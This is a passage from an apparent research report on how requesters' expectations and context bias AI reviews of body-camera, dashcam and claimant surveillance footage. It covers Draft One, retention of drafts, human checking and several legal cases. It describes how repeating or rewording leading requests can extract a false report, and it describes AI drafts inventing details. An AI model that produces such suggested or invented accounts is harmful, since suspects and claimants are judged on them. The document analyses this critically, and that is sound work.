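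Double counting also hides disagreements. *The relevance principle from a causal perspective* (Gebharter and Sikorski, 2026) describes a fingerprint analyst who narrowly favours a match, learns that the DNA does not match, and changes the fingerprint result to agree. The court then receives two consistent results. If the analyst had reported the match, the conflict might have led the court to ask for more tests. An AI report that described only a hand leaving the frame would usefully conflict with an officer's claim that the person reached for something, because someone would have to explain the difference.

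The formal test of relevance doesn't always prevent double counting. Gebharter and Sikorski show this with a contaminated DNA sample. Contamination changes what the sample looks like, so the test lets the analyst take it into account. If the defence also raises it in court, and the court doesn't realise that the analyst has already allowed for it, the court will discount the result a second time. The position of a body-worn camera could cause the same problem. It is relevant under the formal test, but a juror who hears that the camera hung low might mark down a report that already allows for this.

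Gebharter and Sikorski suggest that when the decision-maker treats each item of evidence as independent, the expert should follow a stricter rule and use only additional information that the decision-maker won't receive. They accept that this would sometimes make the expert less accurate. They think that if the decision-maker understands how the items depend on one another, the analyst should allow for the contamination, because an analyst can judge its effect better than a juror can. In both cases, the value of a report depends partly on whether its reader knows what went into it.

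### Asking until the answer is yes

As the earlier example showed, a requester can get a misleading report just by repeating a neutral request. If the model falsely reports a reach in 10% of runs, and the runs are independent, five runs have a 41% chance of producing at least one false report.

The effect on the evidence depends on the true reports as well. If $q$ is the chance that one run reports a real reach and $p$ the chance that it reports a false one, the likelihood ratio of getting at least one "yes" in $n$ runs is

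$$LR_n = \frac{1-(1-q)^n}{1-(1-p)^n}.$$

With $q$ at 50% and $p$ at 10%, a "yes" from a single run has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the requester repeats the request and needs only one "yes", the ratio falls to about 2.4 with five runs and about 1.1 with twenty. The case file contains the same one-page report regardless of the number of runs.

The discarded runs can even reverse the meaning of the one the requester kept. Exactly one "yes" in five runs happens about 16% of the time if there was a reach and 33% if there wasn't. A reader who saw all five reports should therefore halve the odds of a reach, but a reader who saw only the "yes" would multiply them by five.

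Real runs are correlated, because the model gets the same frames each time and often misreads them in the same way, as models did in *Humanity's First Exam*. This makes it harder to get a false "yes" by rerunning the model. Suppose that on half of the clips with no reach, the model never reports one, and on the other half it reports one in 20% of runs. The average false-report rate is still 10%, but the chance of at least one false report in five runs falls from 41% to 34%. If the model always gives the same answer to the same clip, that chance is only 10%.

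But correlation also makes agreement between runs weaker evidence. Five independent reports of a reach, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, would have a combined ratio of 5 to the fifth power, or 3,125. If the runs always agree, the combined ratio is still 5, the same as for one report. A requester can also reduce the correlation by rewording the question each time, which probably makes a false "yes" more likely, especially if each version is more leading than the last.

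### The argument that context makes reviewers more accurate

Curley, Munro and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, argue that irrelevant information doesn't necessarily make decisions less accurate and may make them more accurate. Sikorski and Gebharter (2025) give a convincing example in *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*. Laboratories can now extract DNA from the sweat and skin in a fingerprint. DNA analysis is more reliable than comparing ridges, so a fingerprint examiner who knows the DNA result should be right more often.

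Thompson accepts that examiners may become more accurate in this way, but he argues that the legal system can become less accurate at the same time. He calls this the criminalist's paradox. The invented AI model shows how both can be true. Suppose officers who report a reach are right 80% of the time, and the model reviews only clips that come with such a report. With a threshold of 2, it judges about 60% of the clips correctly, because it misses half of the real reaches. With a threshold of 1, it judges 84% correctly. By that measure, the officer's account has greatly improved the model. But the likelihood ratio of its "yes" has dropped from 22 to 5.3, and a man who did not reach is now seven times as likely to face a report that he did.

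Kukucka, whom Sikorski and Gebharter quote, argues that a person with no fingerprint training could achieve respectable accuracy by always following the DNA result, but that nobody would call that person a fingerprint expert or treat their opinion as separate evidence. Similarly, a model that always agreed with the officer in the example would be right 80% of the time without processing the video.

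The argument for context is stronger if one weighs every kind of error. Thompson scored each correct verdict in his simple legal system as +1, each wrongful acquittal as −1 and each wrongful conviction as −10. When 90% of suspects were guilty, the lowest thresholds gave the best total, because there were many guilty people to convict and few innocent people to put at risk. When 10% were guilty, the highest thresholds were best. An examiner who could tell strong cases from weak ones might therefore improve the total by adjusting the threshold to the case.

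Thompson thinks examiners are badly placed to adjust their thresholds based on the rest of the case. They usually learn about the case from police and prosecutors, whose information may be incomplete or slanted, and weighing the whole case isn't their job. A lower threshold also increases the risk to innocent people against whom the case looks strong, even if results improve overall. He says examiners who adjust their thresholds anyway should at least disclose it. These points also apply to a model that gets its context from a requester who wants a particular answer.

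The argument about independence matters most when someone else, such as a court, will combine the report with other evidence. An organisation that used the AI's answer as its final decision would have reason to want that answer to take all the useful information into account. But the answer would be a judgement about the whole case, and it would be wrong to present it as a description of the footage.

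Part of the dispute is about definitions. Thompson (2020), in *Commentary on Curley et al. Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, presents the formal test adopted by the US National Commission on Forensic Science as a clear line between helpful and unhelpful context. Curley's group answered in *Reply* that a subcommittee had proposed the definition without unanimous support, and that forensic scientists elsewhere had not all adopted it. The choice of definition doesn't affect the arithmetic of double counting. The bigger gap in Thompson's case is that, as Sikorski and Gebharter note, nobody has tested the effect on real verdicts. They doubt that such a study is possible.

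### Whether a human check catches the error

Organisations that use AI review often rely on a person to check its output. The danger is automation bias, in which that person gives the output too much weight when making their own judgement.

Some of the best evidence comes from fingerprint examiners doing their normal casework. When an examiner searches a database for a print, the computer lists candidates, with the most similar first. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, gave 23 examiners 3,680 such lists, with 15 candidates each, and varied the position of the true match. The position affected how often examiners missed the match or called it inconclusive. Examiners also made more false identifications near the top of a list, even when the correct print was further down.

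Favouring the top of the list is sensible in ordinary work, where the true match usually comes first. It fails when the computer's ranking is wrong, which is when the examiner's judgement matters most. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) reports that position had a stronger effect when examiners spent less time on a comparison, and that the computer's similarity scores for the matching prints had no effect.

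Stewart and Kukucka found something similar with faces. Besides the biographical details described earlier, they showed participants three candidates with randomly assigned computer confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale of similarity to the robber, participants rated the candidate with the highest score 4.21 on average, the middle one 3.58 and the lowest 3.20. But the 110 people who picked someone chose the three almost equally often, at 34.5%, 31.8% and 33.6%.

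The scores changed how similar the faces seemed but had no visible effect on whom people accused. With 110 choices, the study could have missed an effect of up to about ten percentage points. Stewart and Kukucka also used white faces for the scores and black faces for the biographical details. They therefore can't tell whether the details had more influence because of the kind of information or because most participants were white and found the black faces harder to compare. If stories influence people more than numbers, an AI report in full sentences is likely to influence them more than a score.

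A definite verdict can also influence people who know they should ignore it. Curley and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants compared pairs of faces labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved", supposedly by face recognition software. The labels affected their answers despite instructions to disregard them. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), 376 volunteers rated pairs of faces after seeing an earlier decision. Curley and colleagues report that a made-up decision could bias people even when it supposedly came from another person. Some apparent trust in machines may therefore be a general tendency to follow an earlier answer.

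*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how people check AI accounts of video. In the study, 917 people answered questions about short news and history videos, on subjects such as the 2025 Louvre robbery. Some had only the videos, and others could also ask an assistant based on Gemini 3 Flash. For one group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds, then gave plausible wrong answers in the third without warning.

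The helpful assistant raised accuracy from 86% to 93% among people who watched the relevant part of a longer video. When the assistant was deceptive, people who had not watched the relevant part were right only about 20% of the time, roughly 30 points below similar viewers with no assistant. Those who had watched it lost between 5 and 9 points. Average confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5 in every condition, so a checker's confidence would not have shown whether the AI had misled them.

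Most participants didn't check the AI's answers against the video. Without an assistant, participants watched the relevant part of the video before giving 75% of their answers. With an assistant, they gave 42% of their answers after asking the AI and watching none of the relevant part. The share who asked the AI and then checked its answer rose when the AI's answers became false, but only from 8% to 16% for short videos and from 10% to 14% for longer ones. Participants also relied on the AI more as the rounds went on, presumably because it had been right so far.

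Watching may protect people less than these figures suggest. The participants chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been more careful in other ways. The videos also contained clear answers. With a dark clip like the invented one, someone who has just read that the man reached for his waistband could watch all 40 seconds and still agree with the report. But a lawyer preparing for trial has a much stronger reason to check than a participant in a paid online study.

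Asking the AI to justify its answer may not help the person checking it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI answers about text, either against the source document or with the help of other tools. They were worse at detecting errors when they saw an explanation written by a language model. They didn't trust the explanation more than the document, but seeing it seemed to increase their trust in the AI that had produced the answer. The paper draws on older research on automation, which found that tools that find information for people often help, while tools that make the decision for them make errors harder to notice. For video, this favours a tool that takes the reviewer to 0:22 over one that explains why the man must have reached.

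Telling people to be sceptical may not be enough either. In *What happened and what proves you wrong*, 293 participants judged an innocent suspect in a police investigation. Telling them to concentrate on the evidence, to try to disprove their own beliefs, or to do both did not make their ratings of the suspect's guilt more accurate. The researchers suggest that the instructions were too brief to change an established habit of thought. Dror also describes the belief that people can remove their biases by willpower as a fallacy.

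No experiment seems to have tested officers, lawyers or claims handlers who check AI accounts of disputed footage. Related work has the same gap. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for investigators, describes human oversight as the safeguard that researchers propose most often but evaluate least. The only directly relevant evidence it found was a test with ten people, in which expert reviewers accepted deliberately false threat reports as often as real ones.

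### When several checks share one mistake

Many people handle a case, and each could in principle catch an error that the others missed. Suppose three people check an AI report and each independently catches 80% of false claims. The chance that a false claim gets past all three is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. If the second and third checkers accept whatever the first has approved, the chance is 20%, although the file still shows three approvals.

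Dror calls one form of this problem a bias cascade, in which the same biasing information reaches several people who should be working independently. For example, an investigator may tell both the fingerprint examiner and witnesses about a suspect's criminal record. In video review, the officer's account could reach the AI model in the request, the supervisor in the incident report and the prosecutor in the case summary. Their agreement would then be weak evidence of what the footage shows, since all of them started with the same account.

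At least one court has rejected this kind of check as support. In April 2024, a circuit court in Multnomah County, Oregon, excluded evidence that a second firearms examiner had verified the first examiner's conclusions. Dror quotes the court as reasoning that the verifier had known those conclusions before starting. A supervisor who reads the AI report before watching the clip also knows its conclusions before checking them.

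In what Dror calls a bias snowball, each person who has been influenced adds something that influences the next. The first person works from the original information, the second also has the first person's conclusion, and the third has both earlier conclusions as well. For example, an officer's account might lead an AI model to report a reach. A use-of-force expert might then conclude from the report that the officer faced a threat, and a prosecutor would have three documents that all depend on the same sentence in the officer's account.

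The people who use a report can also influence what it says. Dror describes prosecutors who ask forensic examiners to reconsider their conclusions or reword parts of their reports to strengthen the case, and defence lawyers who pressure their own experts in similar ways. AI makes this easier, because a prosecutor can send the clip back with a new request and get a different report within minutes. Witnesses may change their accounts too. Sauerland and colleagues cite experiments in which eyewitnesses who heard that a suspect had confessed often changed their identification to match, and witnesses who had supported an innocent suspect's alibi withdrew their support. A false AI report could have a similar effect if investigators mentioned it in an interview.

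Dror believes that bias snowballs are frequent, but his paper supports this mainly with examples. Gebharter and Sikorski cite a 2022 simulation by Cuéllar, Mauro and Luby in which such effects emerged. A simulation can show that the mechanism works, but not how many real cases it has affected. Courts rarely find out afterwards what happened, so most errors of this kind would go undetected.

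## Body-camera footage in police and criminal casework

The AI tools that police most often use on body-camera footage write text from the audio and ignore the images. The best known is Draft One, which turns a recording's audio into the first draft of an officer's report. It is made by Axon, the world's largest maker of body cameras. Hundreds of American police departments use it, according to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026). Fradella and White point out that nearly all criminal convictions come from guilty pleas, so the police report is often the main account used to resolve a case. A sentence in a draft can therefore affect a charge or a plea even if no judge or juror compares it with the video.

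### Who asks the question

| Tool | What it reads | Who asks | What that person tends to want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft One | A transcript, plus details the officer supplies | The officer | A finished report that explains the officer's actions |
| Conduct scoring, such as Truleo | Mainly transcripts | Police managers | Proof of good conduct, or early warning of bad |
| Search tools for prosecutors | Mainly transcripts | Prosecutors | Passages that support the charge |
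| Search tools for the defence, such as JusticeText | Mainly transcripts | Defence lawyers | Conflicts between the recording and the police report |

Report drafting carries the most obvious risk, because the officer who requests the report is also a witness. An officer who used force needs the report to explain why.

Asking an AI to search footage is safer than asking it to describe what happened. A lawyer who searches for "hands up" gets a passage that anyone can play, and opposing lawyers can run their own searches if they have the recording. The danger is that the search will miss something, such as a gesture that nobody mentioned aloud.

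Conduct scoring applies the same questions to every recording, so a supervisor has less opportunity to influence the software's assessment of a particular officer. The department's expectations still affect the scores through its choice of standard. A standard based on courtesy, for example, could give a high score to a polite but unlawful stop. The National Policing Institute, an American research organisation, describes a project in which AI analysed thousands of videos and found that 93% of officers' contacts with the public met or exceeded performance standards. It also reports that AI scores align closely with those of independent human raters. This is encouraging, but when nearly every contact passes, a program could agree with the raters most of the time and still miss the bad encounters.

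### From the officer's narration to the signed report

An officer can influence a Draft One report before opening the software. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) advises officers to say aloud during a call what is happening, what they observe and what they are deciding, because the draft cannot include anything that nobody said. Axon also suggests that they translate foreign speech aloud and repeat what people tell them, since the camera picks up the officer's own voice best.

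This advice probably makes the drafts more complete, but it also fills more of the transcript with the officer's interpretation. In the invented clip, "he's reaching" is the kind of narration Axon recommends, and the transcript contains no other account of the hand. The software may also transcribe the other person's words less accurately than the officer's. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) cites studies in which speech recognition performed much worse on African American Vernacular English.

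After the incident, the officer selects one or more recordings. If the department allows it, the officer can instead select none and have Draft One write the report from a spoken or typed account alone. The officer then enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest. Choosing "Violent Crime" gives the model a category for the incident before it writes the draft. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether that choice changes how Draft One describes a disputed event, though one would be easy to run.

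Next, the software analyses the transcript and suggests details the officer might add. The officer can answer these prompts and type or dictate notes, which Axon tells officers to treat as "an informal memo for your eyes only". The model works the notes into the narrative. If the department uses Axon's records system, the draft also includes what the officer has already entered in other parts of the report.

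The software writes in the first person by default. If the officer in the invented clip adds the note "reached for waistband", the draft might read, "I observed the subject reach for his waistband." A prosecutor who knows that Draft One works from body-camera recordings may assume that the recording supports this sentence, although the officer's note is its only source.

Where the transcript lacks something the report needs, the software leaves a bracketed gap that the officer must fill or remove. Departments can switch on further checks. One inserts absurd statements, such as a sentence about "a group of highly trained squirrels", and blocks the report until the officer deletes them. This tests whether the officer has read the draft, but not whether they have compared it with the video. Another requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Moving words counts as changing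 them, so an officer could meet a 10% requirement on a 400-word draft by moving a 40-word passage.

At the end, the officer signs a statement that the report accurately represents "my recollection of the reported events". The officer can make that judgement without watching the recording. When a department creates a new type of user in Axon's system, the default settings let those users read transcripts and generate drafts but not watch the video.

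The draft may also have changed the officer's memory. Jones and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, showed that a written report can influence what people say about an incident they have watched. An officer who said "he's reaching" in a frightening moment later reads it in the draft as a clear, complete sentence, and may come to remember seeing the movement. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of AI-generated reports on 432 people in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, but their participants knew the incident only from a written summary. An officer who was there has more memories to draw on and a stronger interest in a favourable version, so the size of the effect on officers is unknown.

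### What departments keep

A reader needs to see each stage of the drafting to tell whether a phrase came from the recording, the officer or the model, but Axon's system preserves only some of those stages.

| Material | Does Axon's system keep it? |
|---|---|
| The recording | Yes, for as long as the department's evidence rules require |
| Incident type, charge level and arrest status | Yes, in the audit trail |
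| The officer's typed or dictated notes | No, only the fact that the officer supplied some |
| The first AI draft | Only if the department turns this option on |
| Versions between the first draft and the final report | No |

In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found that Axon's Draft One discarded the first draft when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager had explained at a public discussion that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and prosecutors. Axon then scheduled a retention option for December 2025 in response to new laws. The option is off by default and available only in the United States.

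Even a department that keeps the first draft may be unable to detect a suggestion from the officer. If the draft describes a reach that nobody mentions in the recording, a defence lawyer can see that the AI's text included it, but can't tell whether the model invented it or took it from the officer's notes, because the notes are gone. The difference matters for the officer's credibility. Narration during the incident is easier to check because it remains on the recording.

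Officers can also edit drafts outside Axon's system. A spokesman for the police in Aurora, Colorado, told Westword that officers typically paste the draft into a Word document, revise it there and transfer it to the department's records. Some departments could not list their AI-assisted reports when EFF asked. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said the reports were not searchable. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 from about four months, because each contained a searchable disclosure.

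Comparing drafts with final reports is technically possible. A project document from Axon (2025) describes using a language model to assess the changes between the Draft One text and the report an officer submits, with Axon storing the results. These results could show how often officers correct drafts and which mistakes they find. They would be more useful to courts if departments and defence lawyers could also see them.

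### Whether the drafts save time or improve reports

The first argument for drafting police reports with AI is that it reduces paperwork. Axon told Police Magazine that American officers can spend up to 40% of their time, or 15 hours a week, on what amounts to data entry. The police chief of East Palo Alto, California, was eight officers short of a budgeted 36 when he told KQED that faster reports "without compromising accuracy" would be "a win". His city was paying about $40,000 a year for Axon's Draft One. Axon also says that prosecutors and defence lawyers welcome the quality of the reports. A draft based on a transcript could preserve exact words that an officer would forget or prefer to leave out.

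*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), the best test of the time savings, randomly assigned 42 officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. Across 755 reports, the time from opening a report to submitting it did not differ significantly between the two groups. An analysis of 6,084 reports over a full year gave the same result.

Axon had advertised a testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that Draft One cut report-writing time by 82%. In Manchester, where a report had previously taken about 55 minutes on average, that would have saved about 45 minutes. Adams and colleagues designed their trial to detect a saving of ten minutes, so it could have missed a small benefit but was unlikely to miss one as large as Axon advertised. In Proof News's *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, Adams said he had doubted the 82% figure because it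 came from officers' own estimates. Such estimates can be too high. In a survey after a randomised trial at one police agency, 48% of the officers who had used an AI drafting tool said that it saved them time.

The Manchester trial covered one department, and its software was based on GPT-4. Newer versions might produce better drafts, but a careful officer wouldn't necessarily need less time to check them. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, decided against keeping Draft One after a three-month trial. According to EFF, the deputy chief said reviewing the drafts had used up time saved in generating them. Officers who do save a lot of time may not be checking the drafts much.

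There is less evidence on quality. The ACLU has publicised an experiment, co-authored by Adams, in which 92 police supervisors with an average of 21.8 years' experience of approving reports rated 80 reports without knowing which ones officers had written with AI. They gave the AI-assisted reports lower marks for accuracy (p = 0.038), but the overall ratings did not differ significantly and the approval rates were identical.

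The accuracy result is suggestive at best, because the supervisors rated six qualities and a p-value of 0.038 would not be significant after a standard correction for six comparisons. The AI-assisted reports did score lower on all six, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time if the ratings were unrelated, but a supervisor who dislikes a report probably marks it down on several qualities at once. The approval rates may matter more in practice, because if the AI-assisted reports really were less accurate, supervisors noticed something wrong and still approved them just as often.

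Drafting tools have also had problems with witness statements. In England, Hertfordshire Constabulary tried an application that converts the audio of video interviews with domestic abuse victims into written statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* describes statements that were harder to read than those written by officers, and some that contained invented details. A mistake in a victim's statement could do more damage than one in an officer's report, because the statement is supposed to be her own evidence and she may look unreliable if she later contradicts an invented detail.

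More than 18,000 American law enforcement agencies make their own decisions about such products. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* argues that the agencies lack the expertise to assess these products and proposes that the Justice Department fund independent evaluations.

### What went wrong in known cases

Most of the well-known AI errors in police work seem to have been ordinary mistakes, and nobody has shown that a requester's expectation caused them.

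In the most famous error, Draft One produced a report suggesting that an officer in Heber City, Utah, had turned into a frog. Police there were testing the software, which had picked up the sound of *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, according to a police sergeant quoted by HR Grapevine (2026). The system failed to separate the film from the incident, without anyone having suggested a frog to it. The mistake was harmless because anyone who read the report would notice it, but if the film had been a crime drama, the software might have added a threat or a confession that nobody questioned.

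A test in Australia produced an error of that more dangerous kind. An officer ran Draft One on the recording of a past case involving a person with a hidden firearm. The draft stated that the person had previously threatened a woman's life, but according to the officer, the woman had said on camera that there were "no threats or anything like that". Fradella and White report that the officer caught the mistake by checking the footage. A model that had learned to associate hidden guns with threats could make this error without any prompting. The details the officer entered before drafting could also have contributed, but the published account doesn't describe them. Running the recording again with different incident types would help separate the two explanations.

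In the case closest to a leading request, an immigration agent asked ChatGPT to write a use-of-force report from a short description and several photographs. US District Judge Sara Ellis noted this in a footnote to a 223-page opinion in November 2025 and thought it might explain the inaccuracy of such reports, according to an Associated Press story relayed by Dailymotion. The agent supplied both the account and the photographs, and ChatGPT had no recording to check them against. The footnote establishes that the agent used a method open to suggestion, but not which false statements, if any, came from the agent's description and which ChatGPT made up.

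In October 2025, an AI gun-detection system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a bag of crisps held by a student, Taki Allen, for a gun. School security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal didn't know this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for help. Armed officers handcuffed Allen and searched him, but found no weapon. Nobody had told the software that Allen was armed, although it was built to check every image for guns. The suggestion came later, when the alert led the arriving officers to expect a gun.

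Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, linked her to a bank fraud. Facial recognition software had matched her to a woman in surveillance images. A detective then compared the images with photographs of Lipps and concluded that she appeared to be the same woman. Nobody checked Lipps's whereabouts before the arrest. Bank records later placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes, and prosecutors dropped the case. Like the second examiner of the fingerprint in the Mayfield case, the detective already knew which answer the comparison was supposed to confirm. That knowledge may have influenced the detective's judgement, but the resemblance could also have misled an unbiased examiner.

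These cases can't show how common such errors are, because people notice a frog or a wrongful arrest much more readily than a sentence that agrees with the officer who signed the report. The absence of successful suggestions from the public record is therefore weak evidence that they don't happen.

Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, argues that a company that sells report-writing software could train its model to leave out the company's other police products or present them favourably. Axon, for instance, sells both Draft One and the Taser. Stanley is describing an incentive and doesn't claim to have caught a company doing this. Such a bias would affect every officer's reports in the same way, so it would cause ordinary errors rather than suggested ones.

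### Prosecutors' policies and state laws

Some prosecutors have refused to accept AI-drafted police reports. In September 2024 the King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office, which covers Seattle, became the first in the United States to publicly announce such a policy, according to Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025). The office told police that it did not fear new technology and hoped such reports would become reliable, but that for now it would not accept any narrative written with AI assistance. Such a policy is hard to enforce because an officer can paste AI text into a report without saying so.

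Other prosecutors have asked for less. The district attorney in Santa Clara County, California, suggested that police disclose the use of Draft One in each report. In *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, Jones (2026) reported in September that a small but growing number of Michigan departments had adopted AI report writing and that the Wayne County prosecutor had urged caution. Officers in a pilot in Warren, Michigan, had to write as little as 10% of the narrative themselves. By early December 2026, the spread of these tools had drawn international attention, and The Independent called them a growing concern.

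Utah and California were the first two states to pass laws on AI-written police reports, both in 2025. Utah's SB 180 requires a disclaimer on any report that contains AI-generated text and requires the officer to certify that they checked the report for accuracy, as EFF explains. A disclaimer shows that a model helped write the report, but not which sentences the model wrote or what the officer told it.

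California's *SB 524*, in force since January 2026, requires police agencies to have a policy under which an AI-assisted report names every AI program used. The officer must sign the report to verify its accuracy. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any footage the AI drew on. The law specifies that the draft is not the officer's own statement, according to the AI-policy database ETO AGORA. It also restricts what vendors can do with the information police give them.

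The California Public Defenders Association supported the bill. Its director, Kate Chatfield, said in a California State Senate press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth". Under the law, a defence lawyer who obtains the first draft can compare it with the recording and the signed report. If the draft describes a hand leaving the frame and the signed report describes a reach, the lawyer can ask the officer about the change.

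If the officer mentions the reach before the software writes anything, the reach will appear in both documents, and comparing them is less useful. SB 524 does not require agencies to keep the officer's notes or answers to the software's prompts. A California department that uses Draft One must turn on draft retention to comply, but it can still lose the words that shaped the model's account.

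## Surveillance and claim video in insurance

An insurer that reviews video of a claimant often chooses the footage, pays for the review and decides the claim. Police and prosecutors also choose footage, but a judge or jury decides a criminal trial, and the defence can ask for the recording. A claimant may learn only that the insurer has stopped paying, and may never see the question put to the AI about the video.

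Public evidence on AI review of claim video is limited, and insurers have published little about which video tools they use. *AI Is Reshaping Insurance* (Claims Journal, 2026), written by lawyers, states that insurers no longer treat AI as experimental, but this statement is about claims work in general.

### What insurers use and what vendors advertise

| Video or task | Documented use | Advertised or experimental |
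|---|---|---|
| Covert surveillance | An investigation firm reports AI-assisted review, without naming insurers | Software that picks out moments in long recordings |
| Dashcam footage | Insurers use the footage to settle fault | AI collision reports and models that divide fault |
| Claimants' filmed statements | Lemonade said in 2021 that its AI analysed them | Little public detail |
| Damage | Ageas uses AI on images | Analysis of video filmed by policyholders |
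| Fraud flags | Allianz and LV= work with a voice-analysis firm | Searches of investigators' reports for contradictions |

Insurers hire investigators to film people who receive disability benefits or workers' compensation, which covers injuries at work. Some investigators now leave unattended cameras running. DigiStream's *The Promise & Peril of Unmanned Surveillance* (2025) describes using them to establish a person's "pattern of life", so that the firm knows when to send someone to film. Continuous recording produces hours of footage that is tedious to watch, which is the obvious reason to use AI to review it.

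*Smart Surveillance* (Caranante, 2026), an article for the investigation firm Ethos Risk, reports that many vendors now include AI-assisted review or pattern detection. The software company VIDIZMO advertises a product that analyses many hours of claimant surveillance and finds the moments worth a closer look. Its *How AI Analyzes Surveillance Video in Premises Liability Cases* advises users to treat each result as a lead and check it against the recording. These are suppliers' accounts, so they show that the tools exist but not how often insurers rely on them.

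Insurers already use dashcam footage to decide claims without AI. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6048662*, a British customer complained that AXA had stopped defending her after a lorry driver supplied footage of their collision, and that it would not give her a copy. Verisk, an insurance data company, sells crash footage that insurers can use to check drivers' accounts (*Claims Video Capture*).

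Researchers are also trying to make AI models divide the blame for accidents. Tamura and Shin (2026), in *Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5 ten frames from each dashcam video, along with written notes on the accident and its causes. GPT-5's choice of the mainly responsible party matched the reference answer in 89% of cases. But the reference answers came from an AI model that had seen the same kind of notes, and Tamura and Shin didn't test the frames without any text. They warn against using the system for automated insurance decisions.

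The written notes matter because in a real claim they might come from one of the drivers. *TrafficRAG* (2026), another paper on crash liability, criticises existing methods for relying heavily on the quality of the text they receive. If a model reads an insured driver's account before it assigns blame, it may repeat that account as if it had found it in the video.

Ageas became the first UK insurer to use AI for complete repair estimates, according to tbtech's *Ageas is first UK insurer to use AI*. The system, made by Tractable, works from images. Claims Journal's *Video intelligence engine transforms claims operations and reduces risk* (2026), a press release, advertises a system for video that policyholders film themselves. Vehicle engineers at Laird analyzed more than 250,000 supplementary damage assessments and warn that images can't reliably show some damage that affects cost or roadworthiness,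 according to Claims Magazine's *Visual AI risks missing the damage that matters in motor claims* (2026). Laird has an interest in this conclusion because it sells engineering assessments, but a camera can't film a bent part behind an intact panel.

One of the clearer examples of an insurer using AI on video concerns workplace safety rather than claims decisions. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that Travelers had begun analysing smartphone videos of people at work to find movements that could injure them. According to Auto Express, Allianz and LV= adopted a fraud tool that analyses claimants' voices.

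### Six seconds in nine hours

The following example is invented. A woman receives disability benefits for a back injury, and her doctor has told her not to lift more than 10 pounds. An investigator films her for nine hours over two days. She lifts a bag from her car and puts it down six seconds later. Two other times, she stops walking and holds on to a railing.

A neutral request might be: "List what she does, with times, and describe anything she handles." A good answer includes the bag, both stops at the railing, and the fact that the recording doesn't show how much the bag weighs.

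The insurer could instead ask the model to "find activity inconsistent with the stated restrictions". The model might then report that she "lifts a heavy bag", although nothing in the footage shows that the bag is heavy. Even an accurate answer could mislead. It would mention the bag but not the railing, because the insurer asked only for activity that conflicts with the restrictions. A claims handler who receives only the six-second clip sees 1/5,400 of the recording.

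The lift is also weak evidence that she can work. Suppose 90% of people who are fit for work would lift a bag at some point during nine hours of filming, and 60% of people who are unfit would too. Seeing one lift then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so a handler who started with a 50% probability that she was fit for work should raise it to 60%.

Long recordings also give a model many chances to make a mistake. Nine hours contain 1,080 windows of 30 seconds. If the model wrongly flags 0.1% of windows, and the errors are independent, there is a 66% chance of at least one false flag. If a leading request raises the rate to 1%, the insurer should expect about eleven. Someone who watches each flagged clip can remove the obvious mistakes but may miss an ambiguous one.

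Vendors already suggest requests like the one in the example. Nomad Data's *Automated Red-Flag Triggers from Surveillance Reports and Field Investigator Notes* recommends the prompt "flag activity inconsistent with injury claim". Nomad's software reads investigators' written reports, not the video, so it cannot correct an investigator's exaggeration. In the company's illustration, an investigator reports that a man with a 10-pound limit carried a cooler to his car. The software infers the cooler's weight from the context and lists a contradiction, but the cooler might have been empty. Nomad offers links to the source page as a safeguard, but a checker who followed one would find the word "cooler" and not how much the cooler weighed.

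Nomad also lets insurers make the triggers "more conservative or aggressive", which amounts to choosing the decision threshold. A claimant who receives a list of contradictions cannot tell which setting produced it.

An insurer has good reason to have a specific suspicion before it films anyone. Caranante argues that surveillance should "answer a defined question" based on a documented inconsistency, since this limits intrusion into people's lives. But the request to the model can leave that suspicion out.

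### Decisions that criticised how insurers read footage

Courts and ombudsmen have dealt with selective use of footage for years. The published accounts of the following cases don't mention AI review, but they show which mistakes an AI could repeat.

Pamela Fleming, a litigation lawyer with chronic neck pain, had received disability benefits for more than a decade when the insurer Unum stopped them. Surveillance had shown her driving and carrying groceries. In 2018 a federal court in California ruled that Unum had given too much weight to fifteen minutes of footage, according to Nick Ortiz Law. In the judgment, which LexBlog (2019) quotes, the court weighed that footage and reviews by doctors who had only read her file against almost eleven years of treatment, including two back operations.

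Even video of more strenuous activity may not settle whether a claimant can work. New England Biz Law Update's *Insurance* (2012) describes covert video of a hospital employee jogging, flying a kite and lifting her three-year-old. A federal appeals court still found that her benefit plan's administrator lacked substantial evidence that she could work. One judge dissented, so the footage was open to reasonable disagreement.

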